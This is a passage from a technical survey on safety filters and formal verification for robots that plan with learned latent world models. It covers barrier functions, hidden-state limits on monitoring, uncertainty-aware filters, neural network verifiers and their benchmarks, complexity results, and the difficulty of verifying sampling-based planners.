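In the example of the robot and the wall, if $\ell$ is the distance to the wall, $V$ equals the barrier function $B = d - v^2/(2b)$. Solving the Bellman equation therefore produces a barrier function without anyone guessing its formula.

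It also produces a backup controller, which always takes the action with the highest value. The filter passes the planner's action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the backup controller. In a simulation where a robot arm pushed two blocks too hard, $V$ was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

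### Why reinforcement learning gives no proof

The latent state in one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations has 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution. They approximate $V$ with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error, here entirely inside the world model. For this they change the equation to

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\} ,$$

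with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The discount ensures that there is only one solution, but this solution is no longer the lowest future margin. Take a classifier that outputs 1 for safe states and −1 for failures, and a state from which failure is certain after $k$ steps. The equation gives it the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive for every $k$ from 69 upwards. At 15 decisions per second, the filter could let the robot enter a state in which it is certain to fail 4.6 seconds later. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this error smaller.

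The training also solves the equation only approximately. It reduces the average error over the states visited in trial runs, whereas a proof needs $V$ to have the right sign at every state the robot can reach. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the method averages their values, so a rare spill may hardly affect the result. The classifier and the world model have errors too. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, their filter has no formal assurance, and that even an exact solution would provide assurance only relative to the training data.

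### How well the filters work on robots

The approximation can still be good. In a simulated driving task simple enough for an exact solution, Nakamura and colleagues started a car from 250 states in which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. Their backup controller, which worked from images, avoided it from 240 of them, and a controller trained in the same way on the true state avoided it from 246.

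A physical arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A deliberately bad policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The encoder may well have recognised these as bags of sweets, but the world model had no data on how they move.

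Switching abruptly to a backup controller can prevent a spill but also keep the robot from finishing its task. The filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the action closest to the policy's own that doesn't lower the value too quickly. In tests from three starting positions, with 20 trials each, the unfiltered policy spilled in 62% of trials. There were no spills with either filter, but the policy completed the task in 38% of trials with the switching filter and 80% with the new one. Even with no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could be almost 5%.

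The new filter has to evaluate many actions that the backup controller would never take. In an earlier test, a version whose value network had learned only from the backup controller's actions allowed spills in 20% of the trials, because the network was inaccurate for the other actions it had to evaluate.

### Safety information that images do not contain

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when the latent state lacks information that matters for safety, which violates premise 1. In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when the filter used only an ordinary colour camera, but lifted it every time when the filter also used a thermal camera.

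A standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem. A classifier that used only the colour images was 87% accurate at identifying overheating, but mainly because most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, not much better than guessing.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but not whether one is about to happen. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. When the model also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once.

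Kim and colleagues found partial remedies for both problems. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict thermal images from colour images, so the robot needed no thermal camera during operation. The arm then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at more variable temperatures and often earlier than necessary. For the rice, they calibrated the filter's threshold on recorded spills. The robot still spilled in 7 of 50 trials, with or without the touch sensor. Calibration made the camera-only filter cautious but gave it no information about which bottles were full, so it allowed harmless pouring from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch data.

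### Carrying a latent proof over to the robot

If someone did prove that a barrier function works for the latent model, would the physical robot be safe? Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, give conditions under which it would. Let $E$ be the encoder, $x$ the physical state and $\varphi$ a barrier function of the latent state $z = E(x)$. In the latent model, the controller ensures that $\varphi$ never falls faster than at the rate $\alpha\varphi$, so the fall slows down as $\varphi$ approaches zero. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all relevant physical states, between the true rate of change of $z$ and the predicted one. If $L$ is the steepest slope of $\varphi$, the true system satisfies

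$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\varphi(E(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\varphi(E(x)) - L\varepsilon .$$

When $\varphi$ reaches $-L\varepsilon/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero, so $\varphi$ can't fall any further. The robot therefore never leaves the set where $\varphi \ge -L\varepsilon/\alpha$. If all physical states in this set are safe, the robot stays safe.

Lutkus and colleagues applied the theorem to two simulated cars that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. Their encoder keeps the cars' relative position and the heading of the controlled car. An unknown disturbance could change the relative position by up to 1 unit per second, so $\varepsilon = 1$. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the margin is 0.5, so the controller has to aim for a distance of 5. It kept the cars far enough apart even when the disturbance always pushed them towards each other.

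The conditions are much harder to meet for a robot with a camera. The error $\varepsilon$ is a worst case over all relevant physical states, as in premise 2. The smoother functions that Nakamura and colleagues train would reduce $L$, but not $\varepsilon$. Under the theorem, a latent state also counts as safe only if no unsafe physical state has the same encoding. This is easy to check for the two cars, because the encoder keeps the distance between them. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from camera images to future work.

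### A hidden coordinate that no monitor can detect

The condition on the encoding can fail even if the latent model makes no errors at all. In October 2026, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, demonstrated this with a system that has only two coordinates. One version of it is

$$\dot x_1 = u, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 ,$$

where the dot means the rate of change, $u$ is the action, and the system is safe as long as $h \ge 0$. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$, so $z = x_1$. The latent model $\dot z = u$ is then exactly right, and $\varepsilon = 0$.

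The controller does nothing in two example runs. In the first, the system starts at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$ and stays there, so $h$ remains at 1. In the second, it starts at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.01$, and the hidden coordinate $x_2$ grows as $0.01\,e^t$. The system becomes unsafe after 5.3 seconds, and $h$ continues to fall without limit. In both runs, $z$ and $u$ are always zero, so the latent barrier function $\varphi = 1 - z$ stays at 1, and the prediction error is zero.

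A monitor that receives only $z$ and $u$ gets identical inputs in the two runs, so it must give identical outputs. It either misses the failure or raises a false alarm in the safe run. This holds for any monitor, regardless of how much history it remembers or how much data it has learned from. The transfer theorem of Lutkus and colleagues remains correct, but it certifies nothing here because every latent state also encodes some unsafe physical state.

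A cart that balances a pole can have the same problem. If the encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but not the cart's position, the latent model can still be exact, because the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. The latent histories were identical, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0.

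The argument holds only if the coordinate $x_2$ is completely hidden. If $x_2$ affects $z$ even slightly, as in $\dot z = u + 0.01\,x_2$, a monitor can in principle calculate $x_2$ from the motion of $z$. But the monitor has to divide by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in $x_2$.

### When a finite margin is enough

Hidden information doesn't always rule out a proof. Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect $D$ as the largest amount by which true safety can drop between a chosen reference state and any other reachable state with the same encoding. If $\varphi$ never exceeds the true safety $h$ of the reference state, then

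$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; -\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha} + D\right)$$

at all times, provided that the robot starts where $\varphi \ge -L\varepsilon/\alpha$. The term $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ is Lutkus and colleagues' margin for model error, and $D$ is the price of what the encoder discards. Since the lower limit on $h$ is negative, an engineer has to build both margins into the barrier function and check it again before the robot is provably safe.

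$D$ is finite if the hidden coordinates settle on their own. For example, if the hidden equation above becomes $\dot x_2 = x_1 - a x_2$, with $x_1$ held at 0.5 and $x_2$ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8, the latent barrier function is always 0.5. For $a = 0.8$, $x_2$ never exceeds 0.8, so $D = 0.4$ and true safety is at least 0.1. For $a = 0.25$, $x_2$ approaches 2 and true safety falls toward −0.5, while the barrier function stays at 0.5. $D$ is also finite if safety doesn't depend on the hidden coordinate, or if safety can fall only by a limited amount however far that coordinate moves.

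For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a nearly exact condition for proving safety. Apart from borderline cases, and as long as the visible part of the state stays bounded, a finite margin exists if safety doesn't depend on any hidden motion that grows by itself. If it does, no continuous latent barrier function can guarantee safety. An engineer can check this condition before training a controller, but needs the equations of the true system.

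They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an extra term that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The median estimate of $D$ was 0.03 with the extra term and 0.80 without it. The latent model's error did not show which encoders were better, and was larger on average with the extra term (1.29 against 0.96). With one choice of $\alpha$, the estimated margins left some room for a guarantee in 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term and in none of the 29 others they could evaluate. All 59 of these encoders kept the cart on the track, so the two groups differed in what the theorem could show and not in how the controllers behaved. The margins were estimated from samples, and the encoders took the true physical state as input instead of images.

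### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

Calculating $D$ requires the true state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian proposed a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled by whether they turned out safe. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

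Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. One cell holds 60 of them and no unsafe actions. The other two hold 30 and 10, along with some unsafe actions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject both mixed cells to reject every unsafe action, so it refuses at least 40% of the safe actions. The general proof uses the same counting argument.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a block that only the camera can detect. The first design puts a classifier on the planner's latent state. The second does the same but also uses safety labels to train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

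| | Planner's latent state | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs that ended in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

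Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of the runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached, though it allowed more wall contacts than the other two.

The planner's latent state did not represent the block at all. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state could not tell any pair apart, even though the block was visible in the images. The separate encoder's filter got 86% of the pairs right. Average error rates can also mislead, since one filter accepted 2% of all unsafe actions but 15% of those in which the block was the danger.

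The overlap depends on the size of the cells, so it is useful for comparing encoders on the same data but is not a fixed property of an encoder. For the separate encoder, it fell from about 53% to 37% when the number of latent cells rose from 50 to 200. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions instead of actions chosen by a planner.

### When the world model predicts wrongly

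Even if the latent state contains everything relevant, the model may mispredict how that state will change. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model of a simulated car, trained on data in which the car never entered a certain danger zone. When the model had to predict the result of entering the zone, it predicted that the car would jump out to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have approved the move.

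Like UPSi, their filter UNISafe measures how much several networks disagree, here about the next latent state. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the filter treats the transition as a failure. It does so by replacing the classifier's margin in the Bellman equation with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\tau - u)\} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The backup controller therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. Seo and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a physical arm, including in games of Jenga in which a person steered the arm. They set $\tau$ on held-out data so that the filter rarely mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. This limits false alarms, but gives no limit on how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses.

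*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a case that disagreement between the networks does not detect. A simulated car drove onto a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions were wrong but still agreed with one another, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next image. If recent errors have been large, it checks a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and uses the lowest value among them. On the slippery patch, the error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

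They also tested the filter on a physical arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the images reached the world model 10 steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also prevented many failures. In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often stopped the robot from finishing the task.

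Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the range that the filter considers. With the settings of the tomato experiment, the error exceeds this range in at most 62% of the steps in a 100-step run, with a probability of 75%. They state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and reacts only after an error has occurred. If the floor is wet, the predictions for the robot in front of the wall are correct until it brakes, and by then it may no longer have room to stop. In the two-coordinate system, the filter would never react, because the prediction error is always zero.

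## Computer-checked proofs for fixed neural controllers

The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues transfers a barrier function from a latent model to the robot, but it assumes that the function works for the model. A computer can prove this for small networks. The simplest case is a robot without a planner, whose controller is a trained network $\pi$ that maps each state directly to an action. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it always computes an action in the same short sequence of steps. A planner runs a search instead, which makes proofs about it harder.

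The robot's controller $\pi$ and a model $f$ of its dynamics together form one function, $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$, which gives the state that follows $x$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to turn questions about safety and stability into inequalities about such functions, and how to check them with a verifier, a program that proves statements about neural networks. The verifier has to show that an inequality holds at every state in a region, whereas simulating even a million states would leave the states between them unchecked.

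### What the verifier has to prove

The usual goal is a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system converges to a target state $x^*$. The proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, often a second network. Besides being zero at the target and positive elsewhere, $V$ must shrink by at least some fixed fraction $\kappa$ at each step:

$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) .$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, at most 12% of the initial value remains after 20 steps.

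This inequality is not enough if it holds only in a limited region, because the next state might lie outside. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box $\mathcal B$ around the target and a level $\rho$, and require for every $x$ in $\mathcal B$ that

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in \mathcal B\,\big] .$$

If a state in the box has $V(x) < \rho$, the first alternative is false, so the second must be true. The next state is then also in the box, with $V$ still below $\rho$. The set of all such states is therefore invariant, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the target.

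The first alternative is needed because alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues use, accepts only boxes as input, whereas the set where $V(x) < \rho$ usually has a curved boundary. Without it, $V$ would also have to decrease in the corners of the box, where it often doesn't. Barrier functions are checked in the same way, with a different inequality.

### Bounding a small network by hand

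The robot in the corridor makes a convenient example. Its sideways offset $x$ grows by 10% per step, and its controller steers back by 0.3 times the offset. A network can represent this controller with two ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. With $r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the steering command is $-0.3\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2$. If there is no disturbance, the next offset is

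$$g(x) = 1.1\,x - 0.3\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2 .$$

This is just $0.8x$, but in a network with hundreds of units no such shortcut is visible.

Suppose the offset is between −0.2 and 0.2, and the verifier has to show that it stays in that range. The crudest method passes intervals through the network. Both $r_1$ and $r_2$ lie between 0 and 0.2, so the three terms of $g$ are at most 0.22, 0 and 0.06, and $g$ is at most 0.28. The true maximum is 0.16. The bound is valid but too loose to prove this, because it combines worst cases that can't happen together. The first term reaches 0.22 only at $x = 0.2$, and the third reaches 0.06 only at $x = -0.2$.

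Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping track of how each unit depends on $x$. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $y$ of a ReLU lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha\,y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(y-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives $r_1 \ge \alpha x$ and $r_2 \le 0.1 - 0.5x$, and so

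$$g(x) \le (0.95 - 0.3\,\alpha)\,x + 0.03 .$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x = 0.2$, where it equals 0.22 for $\alpha = 0$ and 0.16 for $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the exact maximum and proves that the robot stays within 0.2 on that side. By symmetry, the same holds on the other side.

Alpha-beta-CROWN works backward through a deep network from the output to the input, replacing each layer with straight-line bounds. This takes about as much computation as one gradient. The tool can also search automatically for good slopes for these lines.

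### Splitting the region

For convergence, the verifier also needs a Lyapunov function. The distance from the centre line, $V(x) = |x|$, will do, and it is itself a small network, since $|x| = r_1 + r_2$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the inequality to prove is

$$|g(x)| - 0.9\,|x| \le 0 .$$

The left-hand side equals $-0.1|x|$, so the inequality is true. But intervals give an upper bound of 0.56 and linear relaxation gives 0.16 at best, so neither bound proves the inequality.

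Branch and bound now cuts the region into pieces and bounds each one separately. If it cuts at zero, the right half has $r_1 = x$ and $r_2 = 0$, so no ReLU needs a relaxation there. The bound becomes exactly $-0.1x$, which is never positive. The left half works the same way, so a single cut completes the proof.

Suppose instead that training went wrong and the network steers back by only 0.05 times the offset when the robot is on the left. The right half still passes. In the left half, an offset of −0.1 leads to −0.105, which is further from the centre line. This state is a counterexample to the inequality, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

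Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by gradient search from many starting points, because a single one disproves the property. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole region before cutting it into pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Li and colleagues usually cut along the direction in which the linear bound varies most across the piece. If time runs out before every piece is verified or a counterexample is found, the tool returns "unknown".

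The position of the cuts can also matter. If the box ran from −0.2 to 0.3, repeated halving would never cut at zero, so one piece would always contain zero in its interior, and its upper bound would stay positive however small the piece became. Lyapunov conditions always cause this difficulty because both sides of the inequality are zero at the target. Verifiers avoid it by allowing a tiny violation, by leaving out a small neighbourhood of the target, or by splitting on whether a ReLU is active instead of on position.

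Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify. A common approach alternates between training and verification, adding each counterexample to the training data. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Gradient descent can improve these bounds because they change smoothly enough with the network's weights. Li and colleagues report that, for a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, networks from certified training were five times faster to verify than those trained on counterexamples.

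### SMT solvers, exact regions and reachable sets

Verifiers differ in soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never reports a false statement as proved, and a complete one eventually settles every question with a proof or a counterexample.

| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation without splitting | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound | Yes | With unlimited time, if true inequalities hold with some margin |
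| dReal, an SMT solver | Yes | Only up to a tolerance $\delta$ |
| Hyperlyve, exact ReLU regions | Yes | With unlimited time, outside a tiny box around the target |
| Reachable sets over a finite time | Yes, for the steps computed | No |

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that make a logical formula true. To verify an inequality, an engineer has the solver search for a state that violates it. The solver dReal can handle functions such as sine, but only with a tolerance $\delta$. It either proves that no state violates the inequality or returns a state that violates a version tightened by $\delta$. For the corridor robot with $\delta = 0.001$, the true margin of $0.1|x|$ is smaller than the tolerance whenever the robot is within 0.01 of the centre line, so dReal could report a false violation there. Li and colleagues add that SMT solvers tend to scale poorly because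 they make little use of graphics processors.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) finds the regions where the Lyapunov network is linear, instead of relaxing the network. The units of a ReLU network divide the state space into regions with flat sides, and the network is linear within each region because no unit switches on or off there. The corridor robot's function $|x|$ has two regions, left and right of zero. Hyperlyve starts in one region, works out its sides, crosses each side into the neighbouring region, and continues until it has found every region.

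A linear function takes its lowest value within a region at a corner, so Hyperlyve only has to evaluate the corners to show that $V$ is positive there. Hyperlyve works in continuous time, where the second condition is that $\nabla V \cdot f(x)$ is negative and $f$ is now the rate of change of the state. Since the gradient $\nabla V$ is constant within a region, branch and bound only has to deal with the dynamics. The regions are independent, so many processor cores can check them at the same time.

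Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, another verifier that runs on graphics processors. The largest robotic example was a simulated two-link arm with four state variables and a neural controller. Hyperlyve verified the arm's Lyapunov function in 143 seconds, while neither of the other verifiers finished within an hour. For epidemic models with seven to ten state variables, Hyperlyve needed about three seconds, and the other two again ran out of time. All three finished within seconds on the smallest systems, and Vibecheck was the fastest on one of the larger systems.

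Hyperlyve's proof leaves out a box around the target that extends only a millionth of a unit in each direction, a gap that hardly matters for a robot arm. Two tools based on dReal had to leave out regions with radii of about 0.0001 and 0.01.

A more important limitation is that the three tests in Hyperlyve don't check whether trajectories stay inside the region under study. Suppose the state spirals slowly towards the centre of a square that extends 1 unit from the centre in each direction. If it starts near a corner, it is about 1.4 units from the centre, and an eighth of a turn later it will have left the square through one side, even though it has been getting closer to the centre all along. Yarbrough and colleagues describe their result as stability throughout the given region, but the tests prove convergence only from a set of the form $V(x) < \rho$ that fits entirely inside that region.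 Li and colleagues include the missing check in their conditions.

In reachability analysis, which doesn't need a Lyapunov function, the verifier encloses all possible next states in a box, uses that box as the new starting set, and repeats. For the corridor robot, interval bounds make the box 1.4 times as wide at every step. The bound on the offset grows from 0.2 m to 0.55 m in three steps, so the verifier can't rule out that the robot leaves its half-metre limit, even though it never does. With linear relaxation, the box shrinks by a fifth at every step, as the true offset does. The guarantee covers only the computed steps, so the method suits tasks with a definite end, such as stopping in front of a wall.

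### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers performed on a common set of problems. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark is especially close to robots that use learned dynamics, because its controller, Lyapunov function and dynamics are all neural networks. The dynamics network models a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, and the combined network has 6 inputs and 275 parameters.

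The benchmark has 80 questions, each about a ring of states on which $V$ lies between two randomly chosen values. The time limits add up to 0.6 hours, or 27 seconds per question on average. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The other tools produced no proofs, although two found some of the counterexamples. This standard test has not grown since the 2025 competition, which used a benchmark with the same number of inputs and parameters.

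Other benchmarks contain larger networks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov conditions for a 2D quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing with generated camera images | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 |
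| Image classification with VGG-16 | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The aircraft collision problems show how much verifiers have improved. Some once took days or did not finish, but three tools now settle every one within a 116-second limit.

The latent world models that robots plan with are far larger than the quadrotor network. The predictor in DINO-WM alone has about 19 million parameters, some 70,000 times as many. Verifiers can handle an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. But for that classifier, they check only changes to the pixels of one given image. If the changes are small, most ReLUs stay on or stay off, and few need a relaxation. A stability proof has to cover a whole region of states, in which many ReLUs switch.

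Covering such a region gets harder with every additional state variable. Halving a box with 6 inputs once in each direction gives 64 pieces. The latent state in one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations has 544 numbers, and halving a box with that many dimensions in the same way would give more than $10^{163}$ pieces. A verifier need not cut in every direction, so this doesn't prove the task impossible, but the largest system in these Lyapunov proofs has ten state variables.

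A latent state also makes the region hard to choose. The encoder produces only some of the latent states in any box, and nobody has a formula for which ones. If the verifier finds a counterexample that no camera image could produce, the proof fails even though the robot may be safe.

The taxiing benchmark uses one way around this for cameras. It builds on earlier work by Sydney Katz and colleagues, who connected an image generator to the controller. The generator produces a picture of the taxiway from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe other aspects of the scene, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The verifier must prove that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

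### How hard verification is in theory

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates this with networks built from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $v$ true-or-false variables and $c$ conditions that each involve three of them. Solving the puzzle means determining whether some assignment satisfies all the conditions. Each puzzle becomes a network with $v$ inputs and $c + 2v$ hidden units that can produce a certain output exactly if the puzzle has a solution. If a verifier could settle every question in polynomial time (its running time growing no faster than some fixed power of the network's size), it could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

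Deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and a violating input is itself short evidence of the violation. The complementary problem, deciding whether the property holds for all inputs, is co-NP-complete. No known form of proof is short for every property that holds, and none can exist unless NP equals co-NP.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a piecewise-linear Lyapunov network $V$ is positive is also co-NP-complete, and so is checking whether it decreases. Checking the decrease condition is already hard for quadratic dynamics. Completeness also requires that a counterexample can always be checked quickly, which is less clear for dynamics with sines or exponentials because a computer can't evaluate these exactly.

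None of this proves that verification takes exponential time. Claims that it does relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and they lost their support when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. P versus NP remains open, and it is still true that no verifier settles every question in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

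A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily give a faster verifier either, because translating a network into a 3-SAT problem can make the problem much bigger. Suppose a network with $n$ units becomes a 3-SAT problem with $n^2$ variables. An algorithm that needs $2^{\sqrt N}$ steps for $N$ variables would then need $2^n$ steps for the network, which is exponential in $n$.

The number of regions that Hyperlyve has to visit can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Yarbrough and colleagues infer from co-NP-completeness that Hyperlyve takes exponential time in the worst case, but that inference isn't valid. In practice, the number of regions may stay small. The Lyapunov network for the epidemic model with ten variables had 24 units, which could be on or off in almost 17 million combinations, but only 107 regions occurred. Four verifiers also settled all 100 networks made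 from logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

### Errors in the verifier and in the dynamics

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues found that 94 results from the verifier NeuralSAT and 58 from another, nnenum, were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one such result among more than 3,000. Vibecheck had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

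These counts can miss false proofs. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark with small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, the next best tool reported 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but it also had ten wrong results on other benchmarks, so some of its proofs may be false. The scoring can't distinguish these explanations. Ladner and colleagues list a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that can be checked separately.

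Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but a robot's computer rounds at every step. If an inequality holds with almost no margin, the rounded network may violate it.

The most serious gap is between the model and the true system. The 68 proofs in the quadrotor benchmark are about a small network that imitates the quadrotor's equations. They do not bound the difference between the network and those equations, or between the equations and a physical quadrotor. Hyperlyve works with the equations themselves, which removes the first difference but not the second.

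A verifier can allow for model error if somebody supplies a bound on it. Li and colleagues treat the error $w$ as an additional input and let it slow the decrease of $V$. For the corridor robot, the condition becomes

$$V(f(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + |w| ,$$

where $f(x,w)$ is the next offset under the controller. This holds with $\kappa = 0.2$. If $|w|$ never exceeds 0.01, the robot stays within any distance of the centre line that is at least $0.01/0.2 = 0.05$, provided that it starts there and the verified box is large enough. This is the same 0.05 that limited the half-width of its tube. The verifier can check the inequality for every $x$ and $w$ in the box, but it can't check that the error of the physical robot stays below 0.01.

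## Proofs when an optimiser is part of the controller

To bound a planner's action over a region of states, a verifier would have to analyse the entire search, from the first random sample to the plan the robot executes.

### What the verifier would have to follow

*Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) counts the work in a typical CEM search over a latent world model. The planner draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and predicting the outcome of one sequence takes 5 model steps. A single decision therefore requires

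$$300 \times 30 \times 5 = 45{,}000$$

calls to the model. Many of these calls run side by side, but each round depends on the one before, so the longest chain is still 150 calls. The model is a six-layer transformer, and a verifier's bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

Between rounds, CEM ranks the sequences and keeps the best 30. A tiny change in the robot's state can swap the 30th and 31st sequences, which abruptly shifts the distribution for the next round. If the verifier's bounds are too loose to determine which 30 of 60 sequences are the best, it has to allow for about $10^{17}$ possible selections in that round alone.

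The robot's state doesn't fully determine the plan either. Different random samples lead to different plans, and in the worst case all 9,000 sampled sequences are bad, so a proof about the search itself can usually hold only with some probability. MPPI planners usually start from the previous plan, so a robot can act differently in the same state depending on how it got there. A proof then has to track an extended state that combines the robot's state with the stored plan, as in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025). For the robot in the corridor, whose state is one number, storing a 20-step plan gives an extended state of 21 numbers. If the search stops at a time limit, the plan also depends on how busy the computer is.

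The best plan can also jump. Suppose an obstacle stands in the robot's path, and the robot is $x$ metres to the right of the obstacle's centre. Steering right ($u = 1$) has a predicted cost of $1 - x$, and steering left ($u = -1$) has a cost of $1 + x$. An exact optimiser steers right for every positive $x$ and left for every negative one, so its action jumps by 2 at zero. MPPI takes a weighted average of the two plans, which works out as

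$$u = \tanh(x/\lambda) .$$

This is continuous, but at $x = 0$ the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ narrows the range of positions where this happens, but makes the action more sensitive to the state. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the slope at $x = 0$ is 100.

### Theorems about the search itself

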